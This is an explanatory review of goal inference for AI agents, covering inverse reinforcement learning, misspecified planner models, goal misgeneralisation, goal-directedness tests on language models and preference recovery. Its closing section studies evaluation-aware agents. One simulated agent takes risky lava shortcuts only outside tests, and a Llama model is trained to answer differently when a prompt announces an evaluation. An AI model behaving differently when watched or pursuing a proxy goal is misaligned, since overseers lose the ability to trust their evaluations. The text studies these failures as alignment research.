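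Watching the mouse in other mazes may not help. A second environment could separate the cheese reward from the empty-larder reward because the observer knew that the mouse used the same soft-optimal planner in both environments. If the planner can be anything, the indifferent planner can contain a list of what the mouse does in each of a hundred mazes. A reward for doing what the mouse does can contain the same list, and reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward does not change the mouse's behaviour in any maze. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this ambiguity as a third kind, alongside Amin and Singh's representational and experimental ambiguity.

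### Why simplicity does not help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot exclude them by preferring simple explanations when simplicity means low Kolmogorov complexity. K(p, R) denotes the complexity of a pair.

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy, because running the planner on the reward function outputs π. So K(π) is at most a few bits more than K(p, R).
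2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The reward for doing what the agent does comes from running the policy and returning 1 if the action matches.
3. So the complexity of each degenerate pair is at most K(p, R) + c, where c is the number of bits these conversions take. This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest one.

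The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing both signs also takes only a short program, so a pair and its negation have similar complexity.

These results are proved, but they depend on the programming language in which the observer measures length. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions add at most c bits. Ordinary languages should meet this condition for a small c, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Explanations of similar complexity can also differ greatly in probability. If each bit halves the weight of an explanation, a difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. A simplicity prior might therefore strongly favour "wants cheese" over "hates cheese", or the reverse, because of the choice of language rather than anything about the mouse.

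Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about what an agent wants and where it goes wrong, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't prove this because "reasonable" has no formal definition, and they note that a definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their evidence comes from the details of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a shopper would have to include how much of each price is bias and how much is preference, which can't be read from the policy. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

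The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for simple agents, since "wants cheese and thinks it is on the left" is not much longer than "goes left". But the main argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were among the simplest, its negation would be too, so an observer couldn't use simplicity to choose between them. The conjecture matters for the stronger claim that preferring simplicity would lead the observer to a wrong answer.

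Other definitions of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. If the observer required the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, a pair could meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in half the states and the greedy planner in the rest.

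### The assumption behind maximum entropy methods

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. No amount of observed behaviour could supply these assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some such assumptions.

Looking inside the agent can help, but it still requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls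 when it is below half, she wants to lose. But this inference requires knowing that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

MEG and maximum entropy IRL avoid the problem by allowing only one family of planners, those that turn a utility function into its soft-optimal policy at some β. This has a different effect on each pair in the table:

- A reward of zero makes the soft-optimal policy uniform at every β, so it can't explain why the mouse always goes left.
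- Requiring β to be positive excludes planners that choose the worst action.
- A reward for going left still fits. To exclude it, the observer has to leave the mouse's actions and position out of the target variables.
- Wanting cheese while believing that it is always on the left no longer fits at all. A soft-optimal planner knows where the cheese is, so the mouse's MEG with respect to cheese is 0.

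The restriction therefore removes the true explanation along with some of the degenerate ones. It is a normative assumption, and a high MEG score does not confirm it, because if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every policy is soft-optimal for some function in the class, whatever planner produced the policy.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Suppose a mouse is at a junction. A crumb worth 1 to the mouse is one step to the left, and a piece of cheese worth 4 is at the end of a five-step passage on the right. The mouse looks only three steps ahead, so going right seems to be worth 0. With β = 2, it goes left 88% of the time. An observer who knows β but assumes that the mouse looks far enough ahead to see the cheese will conclude that the crumb is worth 1 more than the cheese, when in fact it is worth 3 less. The mouse's score for the inferred utility function is 0.33 nats,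 the highest that any utility function could give it, so the observer can't detect the error from the score.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give a similar example. A simulated person crosses a 5×5 grid of ice and holes, where one move in five slips sideways. The grid has two rewards, but a person who plans at most four steps ahead can consider only one. An observer who assumes the person is a Boltzmann planner concludes that this reward can't be much smaller than the other, whatever the other is really worth.

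They also ran a larger test on 20 random decision processes with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated people with several biases and had the observer apply Bayes' rule exactly. When the observer wrongly assumed a Boltzmann planner, the results could be worse than leaving every reward function at its initial probability. But an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed a Boltzmann planner, and so did one who confused two forms of short-sightedness.

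Some error in the assumed planner is unavoidable with people. As Skalse and Abate point out, a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition under which an error is harmless. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the agent's real planner, and suppose that the observer would recover a good enough reward if f were correct. The observer still recovers a good enough reward if and only if

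g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R

where t is some transformation that turns each reward function into an equivalent one. "Equivalent" can mean, for example, that both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In other words, the agent must behave exactly like an agent of the assumed kind with an equivalent reward. Assuming β = 1 when β is really 2 meets this condition, because the agent behaves as if β were 1 and its rewards were twice as large. The short-sighted mouse doesn't meet it, because it behaves like a far-sighted mouse that prefers crumbs to cheese.

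*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the error can be when the condition fails. It uses a distance between reward functions that is at most 1, and is 0 if both functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate conclude that assuming a very slightly wrong planner can lead to a very large error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) also constructs small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it proves that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable. Skalse and Abate object that this result requires a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. They also object that it uses the ordinary distance between reward functions,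 which can be small even for two that rank policies in opposite orders.

The choice of distance matters a lot when a mouse has almost no interest in cheese. Suppose it would go to the cheese 50.1% of the time, but a slight bias that the observer doesn't know about reduces this to 49.9%. At β = 1, the inferred advantage of cheese over no cheese changes from +0.004 to −0.004. The ordinary distance between these reward functions is tiny, but the distance that Skalse and Abate use doesn't depend on the size of the rewards and is at its maximum of 1. A robot trained on the inferred reward would keep the mouse away from cheese. The MEG score here is practically zero, which should give the observer a reason not to rely on the inferred goal, whereas the short-sighted mouse's score gave no such reason.

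The observer can also be wrong about what the agent could do. If a stone blocked the passage to the cheese and the observer didn't know, the mouse would again seem to prefer crumbs. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such errors, which Skalse and Abate describe as catastrophic in some cases.

### Calibrating the planner on tasks with a known goal

If the observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks, they can use known-utility inference to fit the planner to the agent's behaviour in those tasks. They can then hold the planner fixed and fit the utility function in the tasks where the goal is unknown.

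The observer could first put a single piece of cheese at different distances from the mouse at the junction. If the mouse goes to the cheese when it is up to three steps away and chooses at random when it is further, the observer learns how far ahead the mouse looks. The observer then knows that the mouse's choice at the junction isn't evidence of how much it values cheese, and can repeat the trial with the cheese closer. If the cheese is two steps away, the mouse goes right 99.8% of the time.

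Ghosal and colleagues used the simplest version of this method, in which the observer fits only β. Their simulated people responded five times to each of four known reward functions. The method works only if the β fitted on known rewards is also right for unknown ones. This was roughly true of short-sighted people, whose best-fitting β hardly varied between reward functions, and calibration improved the inferred rewards. Overly optimistic people expect good outcomes more often than they occur. Their best-fitting β depended on the reward function, and calibrating it was no better than assuming β = 1. For extremely short-sighted people, whose behaviour fits nearly every candidate reward about equally well, the observer still inferred the reward less accurately than an observer who knew the true bias, even though β was stable.

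Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network imitates a person's planning, the observer can adjust the reward function by gradient descent until the network's output matches the person's behaviour in a new task.

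Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people moving around random 14×14 grids in which seven squares had rewards. One kind planned optimally. Two discounted later rewards hyperbolically, and only one of these foresaw its own temptations. One was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident about this. The other six were noisy versions of these.

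In one method, the network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the observer then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. The network learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, and Shah and colleagues then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour in 8,000 tasks. The table gives the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of simulated people.

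| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming a Boltzmann planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network with no known rewards and no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning calculation, no learned biases | 96 | 48 | 72 |

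Learning the planner gave the best average, but the network is only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation lowers performance far more than learning the biases raises it. Their results support this for people without noise, for whom the exact calculation averaged 96% and the best networks 87%. For noisy people, the exact calculation did much worse than the learned planners. An exact calculation with β fitted on the known tasks might have done well with both groups, but Shah and colleagues did not test one.

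The network that had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start recovered almost nothing, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. But when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this network, using its inferred rewards, correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 62% for the network trained on known rewards and 64% for the one started near optimal. It had learned to make good predictions from a reward function that was useless on its own. An observer who searched over planners as well as utility functions for the highest MEG score could also improve the prediction while making the inferred goal worse.

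Both successful methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption may fail outside simulations, because people often have habits and rules of thumb for particular tasks. One method also needs the known rewards, and the other needs people to be close to optimal.

It may also be hard to find a task in which the agent's goal is known. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because experimenters who inferred people's rewards using wrong assumptions about their biases would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". Calibrating on the reward that developers used to train an AI system could also mislead, because the system may have a different goal. For example, if the mouse that always goes left likes being on the left, an observer who calibrates on the assumption that it wants cheese will wrongly conclude that it has a false belief about where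 the cheese is, and will use that conclusion to interpret everything else the mouse does.

### Choosing from a list of biases

If no task has a known goal, the observer can instead assume that the agent's biases come from a short list. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this by applying Bayes' rule to every combination of utilities, beliefs, noise level and strength of hyperbolic discounting. An agent can be naive, expecting its later self to have the same preferences as it does now, or sophisticated, foreseeing that its preferences will change.

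In their main example, a person chooses where to eat. A naive person who prefers a vegetarian café sets off towards it but passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated person with the same preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues considered three trips by one person, who ate donuts twice and once reached the café by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 59% that the person prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts and treated the detour as noise.

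Evans and colleagues then showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% judged that the diner prefers the café. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, that is hardly different from an even split. The diner is fictional and has no true preference to check against, so the comparison tests only whether the model's inferences match people's. If people's judgements are the standard, the model succeeds by sharing their normative assumptions.

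The method depends on the list containing the agent's real biases. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer whose list includes hyperbolic discounting but not this optimism might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

When the observer knows the agent's bias, the bias can make the goal easier to infer. Chan and colleagues found that, with enough data, all but one of the biases they tested revealed more about the reward, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, they varied how far ahead the driver planned. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost the same way under all four, which revealed only 0.004 nats of information about the reward. A driver who planned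 three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. This revealed 0.70 nats, about enough to rule out half of the reward functions. The observer needs an accurate model of the bias to gain this benefit, because the same driving would mislead an observer who assumed that the driver planned further ahead.

### Limiting the size of the mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers reward functions from several imperfect demonstrators without modelling how they plan. For each demonstrator, the observer states an upper bound on how far that demonstrator's expected utility falls below the best possible. Each bound excludes some reward functions, and the method keeps those that satisfy all the bounds.

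If the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time likes cheese, its expected utility is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the maximum. If it dislikes cheese, its expected utility is 1.6 below the maximum. A bound of 0.5 on this shortfall therefore excludes "dislikes cheese" and keeps "likes cheese", whatever the reason for the mouse's mistakes. Indifference always satisfies the bound. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues select the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy that the observer believes to be worse, such as random choice.

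Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the long way round. They measured error as how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it barely changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. Most demonstrators ignored any given portal, and maximum entropy IRL tends to treat common behaviour as good behaviour. The comparison fixed β at 1, but fitting β would not have revealed that the demonstrators were ignorant of the portals.

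They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to evaluate solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made errors with the others. The trained model ranked a perfect solution above a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

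The method replaces an assumption about the form of the agent's mistakes with one about their size. If the observer sets the bound for the 80% mouse at 0.3, the method rules out its real preference for cheese. At 1.6, the method allows both a liking and a dislike for cheese. When the right values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually while checking performance on a validation set. The observer can estimate a bound more directly by measuring how far the agent falls short in a similar task where its utility function is already known.

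## Inferred goals in new situations and in language-model agents

Observers usually want to know an agent's goal so that they can predict what it will do, often in situations where they have never seen it act. A high MEG score does not guarantee good predictions there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures only how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations the agent reaches. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if they lead to different situations.

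Suppose a mouse starts in front of two doors. Behind each door is a row of ten forks. Each fork has cheese down one arm, and both arms lead to the next fork. Two mice follow the same rule at the forks. Behind the left door they always take the arm with the cheese, and behind the right door they choose at random. But one mouse always goes through the left door and the other always goes through the right. Their policies differ at only one of 21 decision points, yet with finding cheese as the named goal, the first mouse scores 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nats, and the second scores 0. Longer rows would make the gap as large as we like.

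An agent may also pursue the wrong goal skilfully in a new situation, because two goals led to the same behaviour in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. MacDermott and colleagues cite *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In that paper's best-known example, an agent learned to play a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

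In a one-step version of the game, an agent that always goes right scores 0.69 nats for both "get the coin" and "go right" as long as the coin is always on the right, so a search over utility functions could return either goal. When the coin is placed on a random side, the agent still scores 0.69 for "go right" but 0 for "get the coin". Moving the coin therefore removes the ambiguity, but the observer has to think of doing so. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of this kind might separate true goals, which keep predicting the agent's behaviour, from spurious ones that match it only in one set of situations, but they leave this to future work.

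### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's utility function may still be unable to predict its decisions in a new environment, because those decisions depend on what the agent believes will happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much the agent's past behaviour narrows down those beliefs.

They assume that the agent has a world model, meaning a causal model of how its decisions and other variables produce outcomes, and that it takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. A "belief" is anything that follows from the model, and they make no claim about how the agent works inside. They also assume what they call grounding, which means that the agent's model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer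 has seen enough of every decision to know the same probabilities, and also knows the utility of each outcome, which lies between 0 and 1, but can't see the world model.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not. Blood pressure, which also affects the disease, is at one of two levels. In training, 40% of patients are at level 1, where treatment A works for all of them and treatment B for half. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts them all at level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

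The AI might choose treatment B, even though A looks like the obvious answer. 60% of these patients would have been at level 0 without the second drug, and nobody has seen how such people respond to either treatment at level 1, so the AI could believe anything about them. Its world model might have treatment A working for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment B for between 20% and 80%. The expected utility of A minus that of B therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the training data perfectly. In one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%, so an AI with that model would choose B.

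The general bound follows the same reasoning. Suppose the new environment fixes some variable at the value z. Write P_d(z) for how often that value occurred by itself in training when the agent made decision d, and E_d[Y | z] for the average utility in those cases. The smallest advantage that d could have over another decision d* in the agent's world model is

P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] − ( P_d*(z) × E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z) )

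The first term assumes that d brings no utility in unseen cases, and the bracket assumes that d* brings the full utility of 1 in all of them. If the result is above zero, the agent can't prefer d*, so the observer can rule it out. For the medical AI, the result is 0.4 × 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = −0.4. If more than two thirds of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the result would have been positive and the observer could have ruled out treatment B. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour in a single training environment can't give a tighter bound. They also give a longer formula for agents that learn something about each case before deciding.

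Watching the agent in several environments can tighten the bound. The bound is looser under weaker assumptions. For example, if the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be wrong by up to ten percentage points, its smallest possible preference for A over B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI learns that something has changed the patients' blood pressure but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data were.

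The AI may also have learned a proxy for the intended utility, as the agent in the platform game did. Suppose it cares about its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure is good. The bound is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. If the observer can't assume any connection between the proxy and the intended utility, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can't use past behaviour to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

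These are worst cases, because they allow the AI to hold any belief that fits the data, however strange. A real system would probably not expect patients to respond in the opposite way just because a drug had changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the observer can assume something about the causal structure. Without such an assumption, the observer could infer the goal correctly and still fail to predict the next decision.

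### How much of its ability a language model uses

With a language model, an observer can state a goal in the prompt and measure how well the model pursues it. Performance alone doesn't separate skill from effort, however, as with the blocked-nosed and mildly hungry mice that both find the cheese 80% of the time. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues compare the agent's performance with the best that its abilities would allow:

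goal-directedness = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

E[R] is the agent's expected utility, E[R_random] is the expected utility of choosing at random, and E[R_best] is the highest expected utility any policy with the same abilities could reach. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The mouse with the blocked nose can reach at most 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The mildly hungry mouse could have reached 1, so it scores 0.6.

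Everitt and colleagues estimated E[R_best] by choosing tasks they could split into parts and testing each part separately. All the tasks involve three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Separate tests of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
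| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers | The same three, plus building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All of the above |

In the information-gathering task, the model can measure blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. To estimate E[R_best], Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that makes the same errors on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest, and took the average height of the towers. In the plan-and-execute task, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

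Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short when measuring the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then continued without doing so.

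The measure also ranked models differently from raw performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on the measure because they built towers as well in that task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers but did no better than the other models once they also had to plan.

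Everitt and colleagues considered whether models do worse on larger tasks only because the text is longer. They took the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its abilities would allow. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, and similar when the experimenters measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Developers have since released far more capable models, so these results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

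The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If the mildly hungry mouse were just as careless in a separate test of its sense of smell, it would seem to have a poor nose and would score 1. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing the stated goal half-heartedly or balancing it against another goal.

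### A pull that the stated goal does not explain

Arghal and colleagues found signs that something competed with the goal in influencing the moves of the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid tests. They varied wall density and grid size, and the share of optimal moves fell from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal's location and not just favouring one direction.

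When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress this association when the task didn't require a key.

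The 75% figure needs some care because it is based on at most about 84 non-optimal moves, since about 97% of the moves in this test were optimal and no run lasted more than 30 steps. In an open grid, roughly half of random moves would also bring the model closer to the key. The result is still well above that, and it agrees with the separate test in which the model took the key's route in 67% of runs although another route was just as short.

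A score for the stated goal alone would not show any of this. In the grid without a door, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the measure from Everitt and colleagues would give it a score close to 1. Known-utility MEG would fall slightly if detours reduced the utility, but it would fall just as much if the model spent the same number of steps wandering at random. Including the key among the target variables could improve predictions of which of the two equally short routes the model takes, but only by about 0.06 nats per run.

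Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's beliefs by training probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Their best probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. Even in 15×15 grids, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. Another probe predicted that move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before the reasoning.

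They then worked out the best moves on the map the probe had read from the model. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. In these cases, the model may have been pursuing the goal but mistaken about where things were. An observer who saw only its behaviour couldn't distinguish this from a lack of interest in the goal.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so many moves that were mistakes in the real grid would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves matched the best moves in the real grid more often (87%) than those on the decoded map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to choose a single square for the model and for the goal. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but having more candidates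 also makes a match easier. Changing the activity of single layers where the probe reads it did not affect the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses the information the probe decodes. The map probe also had no category for keys, so it can't show whether the model represented the key as something to reach.

### Recovering goals that nobody stated

An observer needs unknown-utility inference to find a preference that they did not think to name. Several groups have tried this with language models, each using a different hypothesis class.

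Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compared a language model before and after training that rewarded it for producing less toxic text. They gave both versions the same prompts and treated each pair of answers as a choice in which the trained version's answer, o⁺, won against the original version's, o⁻. The probability of that choice is

P(o⁺ wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))))

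This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with α as the rationality parameter. Bou and colleagues fix α, so the size of the reward is a matter of convention. Their hypothesis class contains every reward R that is a weighted sum of features from a fixed text encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. They start with a probability distribution over the weights that favours values near zero, then update it using Bayes' rule after each batch of answers.

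The distribution narrowed as the data accumulated. When Bou and colleagues used the average inferred reward to train the original model, its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real reward. This was a good check, possible because they had chosen the real reward themselves. But a distribution can also narrow around the wrong reward if the class leaves out the right one. They treat a widening distribution as a warning of this, though an unsuitable class won't always cause widening. Comparing a model with its earlier version also mainly shows what the training changed. If the original model was already drawn to keys, the trained one probably would be too, and the comparison would show little sign of it.

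In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried something similar with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their candidate rewards were weighted sums of the model's own internal features, and they looked for the weights that best separated the trained model's answers from the original's. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. However, the researchers had paired non-toxic answers from the trained model with toxic answers from the original, so the data already contained the distinction the method was supposed to discover.

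In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues instead ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers and fit utilities to its answers. They represent each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The probability that the model chooses one outcome over another is the probability that a random draw from the first outcome's distribution is higher than a random draw from the second's. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the model's answers can't determine the scale of the utilities, just as choices can't separate the size of a utility function from β.

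The fit improved as models got larger, and the larger models' preferences were less often circular. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to 144 scenarios about education, asking a language model about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. This class can't fit every possible set of answers, even though each outcome can have any mean and variance. The education study fitted 10,296 choice frequencies with only 288 numbers, and no values of those numbers could represent a model that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A good fit is therefore evidence of consistent preferences.

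It is less clear that these preferences guide what a model does. The data are answers to hypothetical questions, and a model could rank a useless key last when asked but still fetch it.

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, used actions instead. They told a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters moving through a grid full of encounters, such as an officer who offers power in return for help with a corrupt scheme. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". They then trained classifiers to identify the character from its behaviour over more than 10,000 episodes.

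The classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time but the belief system only 34% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. Starace and Soule argue that an agent's actions show its motivation directly, whereas the same helpful act could come from kindness, hope of a favour or strategy. The classifiers may also have failed partly because the model did not always act out the character's belief system, so they could not recover it. In one example, a "chaotic evil" character reports a warden's abuse of prisoners to the authorities, which Starace and Soule think reflects the model's safety training.

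The hypothesis class here contains only wealth, safety, exploration and speed. The classifiers had thousands of labelled examples of each goal, which an observer of an unfamiliar agent would not have. The classifiers would also have to assign one of these four goals to a model drawn to keys. They did worse on behaviour from other language models playing the same characters.

The correct answer in such an experiment is also somewhat uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model playing a deceptive character may intend to deceive or may only be following an instruction to act a part. They think that, in the worst case, there may be no fact that settles what the beliefs and goals of current language models are. If so, the assigned motivation is the character's goal but not necessarily the model's.

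### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods assume that an agent's behaviour under observation indicates how it behaves at other times. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies agents for which this is false. An agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal that is more common in tests than elsewhere, such as the wording of a prompt. The agent needn't understand that it is being tested.

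Two accounts of an agent's goals are normatively indistinguishable if they lead to the same probabilities for everything the evaluator can observe. Santos-Grueiro proves that this happens whenever two policies agree in every situation that the test includes, even if they differ completely elsewhere. The probability of any record from the test is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities for the actions taken. These are the same for both policies, so the evaluator can't distinguish the two accounts from such records, however many are collected.

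His example is a 10×10 grid with pools of lava. In tests, guardrails always surround the bridge across the lava, but in ordinary use they are there only half the time. One simulated agent always avoids the lava. Another also aims to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

| Agent | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
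| Takes the shortcut when there are few guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. The second agent did slightly better in the tests, but in ordinary use it failed in nearly all the layouts without guardrails.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one response when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced ordinary use. The model gave the intended response every time with the original wording, but only 16% of the time with 2,880 reworded prompts. Two thirds of its outputs on the reworded prompts were not in the required format, and all but one of the rest were the response it had learned for evaluations. This shows that ordinary training can produce a model that switches its behaviour, but this model had learned to recognise particular phrases rather than the idea of a test.

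Smith and colleagues explain why the distinction matters. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, or because it wants its owner to believe it needs to go out. We can look for the difference by checking whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, changing what a language model has reason to believe can help show whether its behaviour is a reflex or part of a strategy. The rewording test suggests that the behaviour of Santos-Grueiro's model is a reflex. A model that deliberately hid its goals would be harder to examine, because it might recognise the follow-up experiments as tests too.

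Evaluation awareness undermines known-utility inference because the score comes only from the tests. If the named goal is to cross without touching the lava, both simulated agents get nearly the same score. That score is correct for the layouts with guardrails but does not measure how the agents behave in layouts without them.

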